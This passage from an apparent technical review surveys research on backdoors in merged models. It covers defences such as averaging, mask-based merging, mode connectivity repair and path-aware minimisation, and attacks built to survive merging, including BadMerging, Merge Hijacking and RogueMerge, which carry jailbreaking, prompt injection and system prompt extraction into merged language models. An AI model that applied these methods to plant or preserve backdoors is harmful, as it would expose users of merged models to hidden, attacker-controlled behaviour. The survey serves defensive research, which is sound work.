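| All five and the clean model | 12.7% | 3.9% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| Clean model alone | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging a backdoored model with one clean model halves the backdoor's weight changes, but the attack often still worked. Averaging six models cuts them to a sixth.

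Merging five backdoored models, with no clean model among them, weakened the backdoors much more than merging one backdoored model with one clean model. Each of the five doesn't respond to the other four triggers, so it dilutes those backdoors as a clean model would. All five attacks had the same target label, so it seems to be enough for the triggers to differ.

Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, found the same weakness in RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. After they averaged the backdoored model with one clean model, the rare-word attack still worked on 39.3% of inputs, compared with 4.1% for a clean model alone.

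How much merging weakens a backdoor also depends on what the clean model was trained on. Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored SST-2 model with one clean model trained on reviews from another source. The fixed-sentence attack still worked 99.4% of the time when the clean model was trained on IMDB film reviews, but 23.9% of the time when it was trained on Amazon reviews. Both merges gave the backdoored model half the weight, so the number of models can't explain the difference. The IMDB dataset is much smaller, so the model trained on it may have moved less from the base and had less influence on the average.

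An experiment on training length supports the same conclusion. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and the clean one for three, the attack success rate after averaging was 67.3%, well above the rates for the other combinations. Merging in more models compensated for both problems. Adding clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models together lowered the fixed-sentence attack's success rate to 5.1%, and merges of six models with randomly chosen training lengths had rates close to the clean model's.

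The share of poisoned training data made less difference. The merged model's rate for the synonym attack on SST-2 was 26.8% with 1% of the data poisoned and 32.0% with 20%. TIES also gave almost the same average rate on SST-2 as plain averaging, 22.8% compared with 23.1%.

### Backdoors in models that write text

BERT only assigns labels to text. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues also tested three backdoors in instruction-tuned language models. They averaged backdoored models from other researchers with a clean one.

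The first backdoor makes a model judge text as positive when the text contains a trigger phrase. Averaging cut the attack success rate from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. The second makes a model write a particular harmful string, and the models with this backdoor came from a public competition on detecting backdoors. Averaging cut the rate from 98.5% to 2.0%. The third makes a model mention McDonald's in its answers. Averaging reduced the mentions from 3.4% of answers to 0.2%, but this attack was weak to begin with.

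One clean model was therefore nearly enough here, but not for BERT. A backdoor that produces a fixed string may be easier to break because the model has to get every word right. That doesn't explain the first result, where the model only has to make a positive judgement.

These results are encouraging but narrow, because none of the three triggers switches off refusals, the backdoor behavior that matters most for safety alignment. In the string-writing test, the merged model was also worse than the clean model at ordinary tasks. It scored 55.5% on a word-prediction test, compared with 61.8% for the clean model and 50.0% for the backdoored one. Someone who knew which model was clean would do better to use it alone, so averaging is useful when nobody knows which models have backdoors.

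### Merging models for different tasks

Arora and colleagues' method requires merging the backdoored model with others that perform the same task. Community merges often combine models with different skills, such as mathematics and medicine. If only one of the models was trained on medicine, the others may have little influence on how the merged model answers a medical question that contains a trigger.

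Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, using CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written labels. They fine-tuned it separately for six tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), car models (Cars), satellite images (EuroSAT), aerial scenes (RESISC45) and textures (DTD). They then merged one model per task, with backdoors in one, two or four of the models. Most of the backdoors came from TrojViT, an attack on this type of network that uses small image patches as its trigger.

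Plain averaging barely weakened some backdoors. The triggers for the backdoored RESISC45 and EuroSAT models still worked on 86.2% and 100% of images after merging. Yang and colleagues also report that backdoors spread to tasks whose own models were clean. In the same merge, the attack success rate on SVHN was 73.2%, compared with 36.2% for the clean SVHN model alone.

The claim about spreading is hard to judge because the study has no merge of six clean models as a control. However, its merges have backdoors in different places, so a rough comparison is possible. The table gives attack success rates under plain averaging, as a range where there are several merges.

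| Task | Clean model alone | Merge, this task's model clean | Merge, this task's model backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2.4% | 1.2–1.4% | 50.5–53.8% |
| RESISC45 | 42.1% | 15.7–18.6% | 80.2–86.2% |
| DTD | 22.8% | 22.0–26.1% | 72.4–73.6% |
| MNIST | 20.8% | 36.1–60.9% | 68.2–68.5% |
| SVHN | 36.2% | 72.0–89.4% | 92.9% |
| EuroSAT | 24.4% | 83.5–85.6% | 100% |

The merges clearly inherited the backdoors for Cars, RESISC45 and DTD. For EuroSAT, the trigger worked on about 84% of images even when the EuroSAT model was clean, regardless of which other models had backdoors. It worked on 100% when the EuroSAT model had a backdoor, so only about 15 points of that rate are attributable to the EuroSAT backdoor.

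Merging itself probably caused most of the rise on SVHN. The rate was 72.0% even when only the texture model had a backdoor. Averaging also cut SVHN accuracy from 96.3% to 66.0%, and a less accurate model may be easier to mislead.

The evidence of spreading is better for the two digit tasks, MNIST and SVHN. With a backdoor in the MNIST model, the attack success rate on SVHN rose to 89%. With a backdoor in the SVHN model, the rate on MNIST rose from about 36% to 61%. Training on the two tasks probably changes many of the same weights, so a backdoor in one model can affect the other's task.

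Not every backdoor survives a merge of this kind. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, merged a backdoored CLIP model with five clean models for other tasks, using a coefficient of 0.2 for each. Their trigger, an ordinary fixed patch, worked on only 2.0% of images when the backdoored model's task was CIFAR100 and 0.7% when it was ImageNet100. Both tasks involve recognising everyday objects and animals.

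### Resetting suspicious weights with a mask

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), returns some weights to their values in the base model. It relies on a mask M, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each weight:

W(merged) = W₀ + λ₁(M ⊙ τ₁) + … + λₙ(M ⊙ τₙ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the merged model keeps the base weight. The method assumes the base model is clean.

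The person merging doesn't know the trigger, so DAM creates a substitute. For each task, it searches for a small change Δ to the images that imitates the effect of a trigger. The idea is that weights involved in a backdoor are unusually sensitive to such changes. DAM then adjusts the mask to minimise

loss(ordinary images) + α · loss(images with Δ added)

where α sets the importance of safety. It updates the merging coefficients, Δ and the mask in turn. The paper describes two masks, one for weights where the tasks interfere and one for weights linked to backdoors, but the implementation uses a single mask trained on both losses. The method needs unlabelled images for every task, and merging six models took 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

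It isn't obvious why this should remove a backdoor. The method has no labels, so it uses entropy as its loss. Entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even when it is confident in the attacker's answer, so the loss can be equally low whether or not the trigger changes the model's output.

The results are averages over all six tasks.

| Method | Accuracy, two backdoors | Attack success, two backdoors | Accuracy, four backdoors | Attack success, four backdoors |
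|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.5% | 53.8% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| Tuned coefficients, no mask | 85.5% | 37.1% | 85.6% | 40.7% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 35.8% | 85.9% | 36.1% |
| Six separate clean models | 91.2% | 24.8% | 91.2% | 24.8% |

Most of the improvement over averaging came from tuning a separate coefficient for each layer, which makes the merge more accurate and isn't meant as a defence. The mask lowered attack success by a further 1.3 points with two backdoors and 4.6 points with four. In the merge with two backdoors, the EuroSAT trigger still worked on 85.6% of images after DAM, a serious failure that the average attack success rates don't show. It worked on 39.5% to 57.5% in DAM merges where the EuroSAT model was clean.

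### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Pawlak and colleagues define a backdoor vector b as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The backdoored model's task vector is the clean task vector plus b, so merging multiplies both by the same coefficient:

λ₁τ₁ = λ₁τ(clean) + λ₁b

Lowering the coefficient therefore weakens the backdoor and the useful skill together.

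A simplified calculation shows when the weakened backdoor still works. Take one input with the trigger, and compare the merged model's score for the correct answer with its score for the attacker's answer. If the models are close together, each one affects the gap roughly in proportion to its coefficient. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that a merged model's internal features closely match the same mixture of the individual models' features. The attack then succeeds when

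λ₁h > g + λ₂s₂ + … + λₙsₙ

- h is how far the backdoored model's changes push towards the attacker's answer.
- g is how strongly the base model already favours the correct answer.
- sᵢ is how far partner i's changes push towards the correct answer.

Suppose the base has no preference (g = 0), the backdoored model pushes with strength 3 and each clean partner pushes back with strength 1. A plain average gives every model the same coefficient, so we can compare the total strengths directly. The attack works with one clean partner (3 against 1) but fails with five (3 against 5). If one of those five has the same backdoor instead, the attack works again, because the two backdoored models push with a combined strength of 6 against 4.

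Real networks are more complicated, but the experiments broadly agree. Li and colleagues report that when several models share a backdoor, averaging them protects only as well as merging fewer models would. Another of their results suggests that triggers that are merely similar can have the same effect. They backdoored image classifiers with two attacks, BadNet and PhysicalBA. Averaging the PhysicalBA model with a clean one cut its attack success rate to 10.1%, the same as for a clean model, but averaging it with the BadNet model left both attacks working on about 40% of images. The rates for the two triggers were almost identical under all four merging methods tested, so each model was probably responding to the other's trigger.

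Models can share a backdoor without attackers coordinating. Two people who fine-tune on the same poisoned public dataset could publish models with the same trigger. Someone merging five models with different names may therefore be combining fewer independent models than it appears.

Models trained for other tasks usually add little to the right-hand side of the inequality, because their training hardly changes how they respond to the inputs in question. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a competing answer by adding a clean model for each backdoored task. The average attack success rate was 29.5% with two backdoors and 33.6% with four, far below the rates for plain averaging in the earlier merges. Accuracy was also about 10 points higher, so the new merges were probably better in other ways too, and the competing answers may explain only part of the drop.

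Without a same-task partner, the main opposition to the backdoor comes from the base model, and the coefficient's size becomes important. If h = 3 and g = 0.7, a coefficient of 1/6 gives the backdoor a strength of 0.5, which is below g, so the attack fails. A coefficient of 0.3 gives 0.9, and the attack works. Pawlak and colleagues saw a similarly steep rise in attack success when they added a backdoor vector to a clean model with increasing coefficients, while clean accuracy stayed level.

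The base model's role may also explain why the fixed patch faded in merges for different tasks while many of the TrojViT triggers survived. CLIP can classify many images before fine-tuning, and an ordinary patch is unlikely to change its prediction, so g is positive. TrojViT optimises its patches to cause misclassification, which could make g small or negative. If g is negative, the trigger may work without a backdoored model. Pawlak and colleagues found that triggers optimised against the base model can work even on merges made entirely from clean models.

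## Repairing a backdoored network along a path between models

Averaging gives little protection when the merged models share a backdoor. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a repair that can work even then, now usually called mode connectivity repair. It joins two backdoored models with a curve through weight space, trains the curve on a small set of clean data, and keeps a model from partway along it.

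### How the repair works

Call the weights of the two backdoored networks w₁ and w₂. Models on the straight line between separately trained networks usually perform badly, but a curve can avoid this region. Zhao and colleagues use a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The curve starts at w₁ and ends at w₂. The bend point θ is a third full set of weights, which pulls the curve away from the straight line. The repair has five steps:

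1. Fix w₁ and w₂ as the ends of the curve.
2. Pick a random t and compute the model φ(t).
3. Measure that model's loss on some clean, correctly labelled images, and adjust θ to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with new values of t, which lowers the average loss along the whole curve.
5. Choose one value of t and keep the model at that point.

At the midpoint, t = ½, the formula gives

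φ(½) = ¼ · w₁ + ½ · θ + ¼ · w₂

If a weight is 0.40 in the first model, 0.80 in the second and 0.20 at the bend θ, its value at the curve's midpoint is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40, whereas a plain average of the two models would give 0.60. If θ were the plain average of the two models, the curve would be a straight line between them. Path repair therefore merges the two models and adds a correction learned from clean data.

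The midpoint of the path is farthest from both backdoored models, but usually also the least accurate on ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues mostly report models closer to one end. At t = 0.1, the weights are a mixture of 81% first model, 18% bend point and 1% second model.

### Results on image classifiers

They tested the repair on two standard types of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, using CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers). The trigger was a white block in the corner of the picture. The models at both ends of each curve were trained on the same poisoned data, so they had the same backdoor.

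The next table gives results by the number of clean images used to train the curve. Before the repair, the two VGG models had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and the two ResNet models had 95% and 92%. In all four models, the trigger worked on at least 98% of images.

| Clean images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (VGG) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (VGG) | Clean accuracy, SVHN (ResNet) | Attack success, SVHN (ResNet) |
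|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.8% | 94% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 80% | 1.5% | 93% | 3.6% |
| 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 89% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 82% | 16% |

These are the models at t = 0.1 for VGG and t = 0.2 for ResNet. Using fewer clean images mainly lowered clean accuracy, and the backdoor was nearly gone in most cases. Zhao and colleagues report that most models between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the trigger. They found similar results when the trigger changed each class to a different wrong label and when the two models had been trained on different amounts of poisoned data.

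They compared the repair with four simpler methods. Fine-tuning trains the backdoored model further on the same clean images, while retraining uses them to train a new model from scratch. Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to matter least, then fine-tunes the rest. The fourth method adds random noise to the weights. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, with 250 clean images.

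| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG | CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN, VGG | SVHN, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair | 77% / 3.3% | 77% / 2.3% | 87% / 9% | 89% / 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 74% / 1.9% | 83% / 20% | 89% / 30% | 89% / 63% |
| Retraining | 30% / 3.2% | 29% / 8.2% | 54% / 4.7% | 34% / 2.2% |
| Pruning | 82% / 79% | 79% / 86% | 89% / 86% | 91% / 92% |
| Random noise | 21% / 97% | 12% / 95% | 22% / 79% | 13% / 51% |

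Pruning kept the most accuracy in three of the four cases but left the backdoor working, while retraining produced a safe but nearly useless model. Fine-tuning was the only serious alternative to path repair. It did about as well on the CIFAR-10 VGG model but left much more of the backdoor in the other three cases.

Choosing t is difficult in practice. The best-performing models came from t = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the network. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which tends to be highest near the ends of the curve, where the backdoor is also strongest. Models well away from both ends are safer but somewhat less accurate.

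Zhao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and releases two models with a fully backdoored path between them. The defender's own curve still removed the backdoor, but over a narrower range, roughly t = 0.25 to 0.75. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.27 had a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 3.8%. Fine-tuning was nearly as good, at 88% and 4.1%.

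### Why clean accuracy holds and the backdoor fades

Clean accuracy stays high along the path because training optimizes it directly. The models at both ends already classify ordinary images well, and training adjusts θ until the models between them do too.

It is harder to explain why the backdoor fades. None of the clean images contain the trigger, so training on them does not directly favor either keeping or removing the response to it. A plausible explanation is that two separately trained networks detect the same trigger with different hidden units. Mixing their weights would then disrupt both this detection and ordinary classification, and training on clean data would restore only the classification.

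Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored model and found that these classified ordinary images badly while the attack mostly still worked. They take this as evidence that a good repair is unlikely to turn up by chance. However, the noise in each weight was about as large as the difference between the two models at the ends of the path, which was enough to wreck the network. A wrecked network that gives the attacker's label to almost everything would also have a high attack success rate.

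Second, they compared input gradients, which measure how a model's loss responds to small changes in the image. The gradients of models along the curve were similar to those of the end models on clean images, but less similar on images with the trigger. This confirms that the repaired models process triggered images differently, but doesn't explain why the training had this effect.

### When only one model is available

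Someone who downloads a suspicious model often has no second version of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean data and training a curve from the original to the copy. In their CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning on 2,000 images had already removed the trigger's effect. A curve trained on 250 images also removed the backdoor at t = 0.25, but the model at that point was less accurate on clean images than the fine-tuned copy, so the defender in this test could have used the copy instead.

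Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested path repair with a single backdoored model against a wider range of triggers. By default, they used the same model for both ends. If w₁ = w₂ = w, the formula reduces to

φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t) · (θ − w)

which is a straight line from w towards θ and back again. It gets at most halfway to θ, at t = ½. In this setting, path repair is close to ordinary fine-tuning followed by a partial return to the backdoored model, and there is no second network whose different hidden units could disrupt the backdoor.

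Neural Attention Distillation first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data. It then trains the original on the same data and penalises differences between the two models' attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly. Because the fine-tuned copy responds less to the trigger, the original learns to respond less to it too.

The table shows attack success rates after each repair. Every method used clean images amounting to 5% of the training data, and the path models are those at t = 0.3 in the default setting.

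| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Path repair, identical ends | Path repair, one end fine-tuned | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Patch optimised for the network | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% | 19.6% |
| Random noise over the picture | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% | 4.0% |
| Patch with adversarial noise, labels left correct | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% | 9.2% |
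| Wave pattern over the picture | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Reflection | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% |
| Average | 37.4% | 25.6% | 31.8% | 7.2% |

Clean accuracy was similar throughout. The default path repair averaged 79.8% and attention distillation 80.8%, compared with 83.5% before any repair.

Path repair worked against some triggers but left others largely intact, and replacing one end with a fine-tuned copy made the repair less effective every time. Li and colleagues suspect that complicated noise in a trigger makes it hard to find a clean path. They also report that path repair converges much more slowly than attention distillation. They trained the curve for 100 passes over the clean data, whereas attention distillation needed about ten after the copy had been fine-tuned. When both methods could use 20% of the training data as clean images, they removed nearly all six backdoors.

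The comparison probably understates how well path repair works, because Li and colleagues never gave it two separately trained models and adjusted the strength of their own method for each attack. But a defender with only one suspicious model also lacks a second separately trained model, and these results suggest that path repair is a poor choice in that case.

### Attacks that withstood the repair

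*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) studied a backdoor whose trigger differs from picture to picture. A second network generates each trigger, and a trigger made for one picture generally doesn't work on another. The paper's backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.7% and an attack success rate of 99.3%.

They ran path repair on this backdoor and compared, along the curve, the share of clean images the model got wrong with the share of triggered images on which the attack failed. A successful repair would have kept the first low and raised the second to nearly 100%. Instead, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images, the two were at most 20 percentage points apart, so the backdoor weakened only a little more than the model's accuracy on clean images did.

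This may be because these triggers overlap with the features the network uses for normal classification. Nguyen and Tran note that the triggers are hard to distinguish from adversarial noise, small changes to a picture that can mislead even clean models. Repairing the network might not protect it against triggers that work partly like such noise.

Path repair also failed on video trackers, which follow an object from frame to frame. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) backdoored a tracker to lose the object when a small black-and-white square appears. They trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start and connected the two with a path. The table gives tracking precision, or how well the tracker locates the centre of the object, when the trigger appears only in the first frame.

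| Tracker | Ordinary videos | Videos with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4% | 80.9% |
| Backdoored | 84.0% | 25.5% |
| Repaired with 5% clean data | 82.0% | 17.3% |
| Repaired with 10% clean data | 84.1% | 22.1% |

The repair preserved normal tracking but did nothing to restore tracking under the trigger. Here the two endpoint models did come from different random starts, so the failure can't be due to their being too similar. Li, Zhong and colleagues conjecture that tracking is more complicated than classification and that repairing individual frames isn't enough. They tested only the midpoint of the curve, for one type of tracker. Fine-tuning the same tracker also left its scores more than 40 points lower on triggered videos than on ordinary ones, so the attack resists clean-data repairs more generally.

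### Purified models that regain the backdoor

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily image classifiers relearn a backdoor after repair, or "purification". They tested five recent purification methods, but not path repair. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, which they call exact purification. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use this method.

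They then trained each CIFAR-10 model briefly on 1,000 images, at most ten of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The figures are attack success rates for ResNet-18, averaged over four attacks that each poisoned 5% of the original training data.

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
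| Fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Reconstructed triggers (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |

All five practical methods seemed to remove the backdoor at first, but the purified models regained most of it almost immediately when fine-tuned on a few poisoned images. The model that never had a backdoor didn't learn one from the same images, so the purified models must have kept something of the original backdoor. Anyone who fine-tunes a purified model on data that might be poisoned therefore risks restoring the backdoor.

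An attacker can sometimes exploit a purified model without changing its weights. Min and colleagues trained a generator to add small changes to triggered images that imitate the effect of relearning. These changes raised the attack success rate on purified models by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean models. When the defender used a different purification method from the one the generator was built for, the attack worked on 32% of images.

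To find out why purified models relearn backdoors so quickly, Min and colleagues tested mixtures of the backdoored and purified models along the straight line between them. With most purification methods, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. Most methods seem to stop as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves the purified model close to weights where the trigger still works.

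This is a concern for path repair too. A model at t = 0.1 on the curve is still 81% the first backdoored model, so it may relearn the backdoor just as easily. A model nearer the middle might be more secure but would usually be less accurate. Applying the same relearning test along a repaired curve would show how easily models at each point relearn the backdoor.

### Moving the repaired model further away

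Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation, which trains the model to ignore the trigger even after a step back towards its backdoored state. It starts from the backdoored model W₀ and needs some clean images, along with a reconstruction of the trigger from BTI. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Move a distance ρ from the current weights W towards W₀, which gives a temporary model that is more vulnerable to the trigger.
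2. Measure the temporary model's loss on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger and correct labels.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to update W.

As a formula, with η as the learning rate:

W ← W − η · ∇L(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖)

If W is at a distance of 2 from W₀ and ρ is 0.5, the temporary model is a quarter of the way back to W₀. If W is only just free of the backdoor, the temporary model will still have a high loss, so training keeps moving W away from W₀.

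In the ResNet-18 test, path-aware minimisation lowered the average attack success rate to 2.2%, and relearning raised it only to 4.6%. For BTI, the fairest comparison because it uses the same reconstructed triggers, relearning raised the rate to 92.1%. Path-aware minimisation reduced clean accuracy from 94.6% in the backdoored models to 92.7%. Measurements along the straight line confirmed that it had moved the models further from the backdoor, much as exact purification does.

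The results were less consistent on other data. After relearning, the average attack success rate was 1.0% on CIFAR-100 but 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, where one attack reached 14.3%. Min and colleagues also used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. They report that results change little once ρ is above 0.3, so this may not matter much. Larger values protect better but reduce clean accuracy, so they suggest choosing ρ to keep accuracy above a set minimum.

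### Applying path repair to language models

All these experiments used image classifiers or video trackers, so they provide no direct evidence that path repair works on large language models. Min and colleagues leave language models to future work.

The method would also be more demanding there, because the bend point has as many weights as the model itself. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model means training another 7 billion weights. If path repair depends on a mismatch between the hidden units of the two endpoint models, it may also be weaker on fine-tunes of the same base model, the kind people usually merge.

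As with tuning merging coefficients, the clean data would have to include harmful requests paired with refusals. Otherwise, the training could weaken refusals while removing a backdoor.

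## Backdoors made to survive merging

Most of the backdoors described so far were designed for a single model, and merging often weakened them. An attacker who expects others to merge the model can design a backdoor to withstand it, and three studies report backdoors that survive merging almost intact.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, set out the threat model that later studies have mostly followed. The attacker contributes one model to the merge, and all the other contributors are honest. The attacker has the public base model and data for one task, but doesn't know the merging method, the merging coefficients or which other models will be included.

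The attacker wants the trigger to work in the merged model without lowering its clean accuracy. The contributed model also has to perform well on its own, or nobody will choose it. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese mathematics model that researchers built from community fine-tunes on Hugging Face, chosen for their language and mathematics skills. A malicious model could get into such a merge by scoring well on benchmarks. It could also come from one of several companies that have agreed to pool their models.

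The backdoor can target the attacker's own task or another contributor's. In the second case, an attacker might publish a classifier of everyday objects that makes the merged model classify any traffic sign bearing the trigger as a stop sign. In both cases, the attacker's model contains the backdoor before merging, unlike models that become harmful only once merged.

### Why a backdoor can outlast dilution

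Leaving the other models aside, the earlier condition for a backdoor to work in a merged model is

λh > g

where λ is the malicious model's merging coefficient, h is how strongly its changes push towards the attacker's answer, and g is how strongly the base model favours the correct answer. An ordinary backdoor only has to work in the attacker's own model, where λ is 1, so it can fail once merging lowers λ. In the earlier example, with h = 3 and g = 0.7, it failed at λ = 1/6.

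There are two ways to make a backdoor less sensitive to the coefficient:

- **A larger h** leaves enough of a push after merging has shrunk it. With h = 9, the push at λ = 1/6 is 1.5, well above 0.7. But larger weight changes are more likely to damage the model's ordinary abilities.
- **A smaller g** leaves less to overcome. If the trigger already misleads the untouched base model, g is negative and the attack can work at any coefficient, unless the other models push back.

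Backdoors are even harder to preserve in language models, because these models write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and an early mistake affects everything after it. If a merged model has a 90% chance of getting each of ten tokens right, it produces the attacker's whole output only 35% of the time.

### Image classifiers

Zhang, Chi and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a backdoor built for merging. They merged six CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different task, with one model supplied by the attacker. The table gives attack success rates on the attacker's own task, with ranges covering five merging methods. BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor are older attacks designed for single models.

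| Attack | Before merging | Merged, CIFAR100 | Merged, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.2–5.0% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 5.4–28.3% | 3.2–25.1% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 96.7–99.5% | 99.8–100% |

BadMerging succeeded on 89% to 99.8% of images when it targeted another contributor's task, recognising car models. In all these merges, accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.2 percentage points of that of a merge made only from clean models.

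BadMerging combines a trigger that already misleads the base model with a backdoor in the contributed model. Neither is enough alone, since after merging the attack worked on 11% to 52% of images with only the trigger and on 0.4% to 22% with only the backdoor training.

In another test, five clean models for other tasks were merged by task arithmetic, and the trigger worked on 96% of CIFAR100 images even without a malicious model. Adding a clean CIFAR100 model to the merge lowered this to 18%, while adding the malicious CIFAR100 model instead raised it to 98%. So the attack succeeds partly because the malicious model takes the place of a clean CIFAR100 model that would have made the trigger much less effective.

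Keeping the other models secret from an attacker gives little protection. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues let the attacker use the other contributors' task vectors, the attack's success rate rose only from 98.1% to 100%. Task vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042, so the other models hardly interfered with the backdoor.

The attack weakened somewhat as more tasks were merged, from working on 100% of images from the attacker's task with two tasks to 92.5% with eight. Using a larger version of CLIP lowered success by about 8 to 10 percentage points, and one choice of target car lowered it to 86.8%.

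A backdoor is harder to preserve when many models for the same task are merged, because each clean model weakens it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues report success rates above 90% in this setting too. But when Pawlak and colleagues averaged one BadMerging model with nine clean models for the same task, the attack worked on only 27% of CIFAR100 images and 84% of ImageNet100 images, with standard deviations across runs of 12 and 8 points.

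### Language models with a fixed response

BadMerging doesn't carry over directly to language models. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama-3-8B in *Merge Hijacking*, and the trigger never worked, even before merging. They think BadMerging's training method doesn't suit models that generate text.

Their own attack, Merge Hijacking, relies mainly on a larger h. The attack amplifies the weight changes that carry the backdoor, then trains the model to do its advertised task well. They tested it on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B with four merging methods, including task arithmetic and DARE. Each merge combined three models fine-tuned for short classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The trigger was meant to make the merged model answer with one fixed word.

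On Llama-3-8B, the attack worked on 91.8% to 100% of triggered inputs, and Yuan and colleagues report success rates above 90% for the other two models. On ordinary inputs, the Llama merges were at most 3.4 points less accurate than clean merges.

Too little amplification cut the attack's success rate on one of the three tasks from 100% to 0%, while too much left accuracy on ordinary inputs 9 to 15 points below the clean merge. One version of LoBAM, an earlier attack that also relies on amplification, reached 100% success. But its malicious model scored 0% on its own task before merging, so anyone who tested that model first would have rejected it.

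Merge Hijacking also weakened in other conditions:

- **A small share of the merge.** Success was low when the malicious model had a very small share, although a share of 20% was still enough for a high success rate.
- **Rewritten inputs.** Having another language model paraphrase the inputs cut success to between 38% and 45%, because the rewriting often removed the trigger.
- **Corrected outputs.** CLEANGEN, a defence that replaces suspicious tokens with those of a reference model, cut success to 0%. But it also lowered accuracy on the hate speech task from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attacker's aim was to reverse the model's labels instead of producing a fixed word, the attack still worked on 70% to 72% of inputs.

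Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples and then pruning it had no effect on the backdoor.

Most of Yuan and colleagues' evidence comes from short classification tasks, which are easy for an attacker because a single wrong word counts as success. They also report that the attack worked in merges for mathematics and programming.

### Jailbreaks and other harms

RogueMerge extends the attack to four kinds of harm. One is an ordinary backdoor with a trigger. The other three make the merged model more vulnerable in general:

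- **Jailbreaking** gets the model to answer harmful requests.
- **Prompt injection** hides instructions in the model's input that override the user's.
- **System prompt extraction** gets the model to reveal its confidential standing instructions.

RogueMerge is designed to prepare a malicious model for many possible merges instead of one. The attacker simulates a range of merging coefficients and disturbances from other models, and trains the harmful behaviour to persist across them. Adding the same harmful examples to ordinary fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked before merging but never afterwards.

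Zhang, He and colleagues tested more than 170 merged models and six merging methods. Most of the merges combined Llama-3-8B models for instruction following, mathematics, medicine and multilingual questions. For the jailbreaking tests, they also merged in a safety-trained model, so the attack had to overcome its safety training.

The table gives success rates averaged over four merging methods. The first figure in each cell is for prompts similar to those the attacker trained on, and the second is for unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

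| Harm | Clean merge | Best earlier attack | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% / 0% | 22.5% / 51.9% | 100% / 99.3% |
| Prompt injection | 29.5% / 34.6% | 43.3% / 44.4% | 48.3% / 47.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 2.0% / 27.0% | 18.5% / 53.5% | 77.3% / 68.3% |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8% / 8.0% | 39.8% / 39.4% | 78.0% / 78.9% |

The RogueMerge paper's abstract reports an improvement from 20% to 80% for jailbreaking, which is roughly true for familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, which matter more in practice, RogueMerge beat the best earlier attack by only about 15 percentage points.

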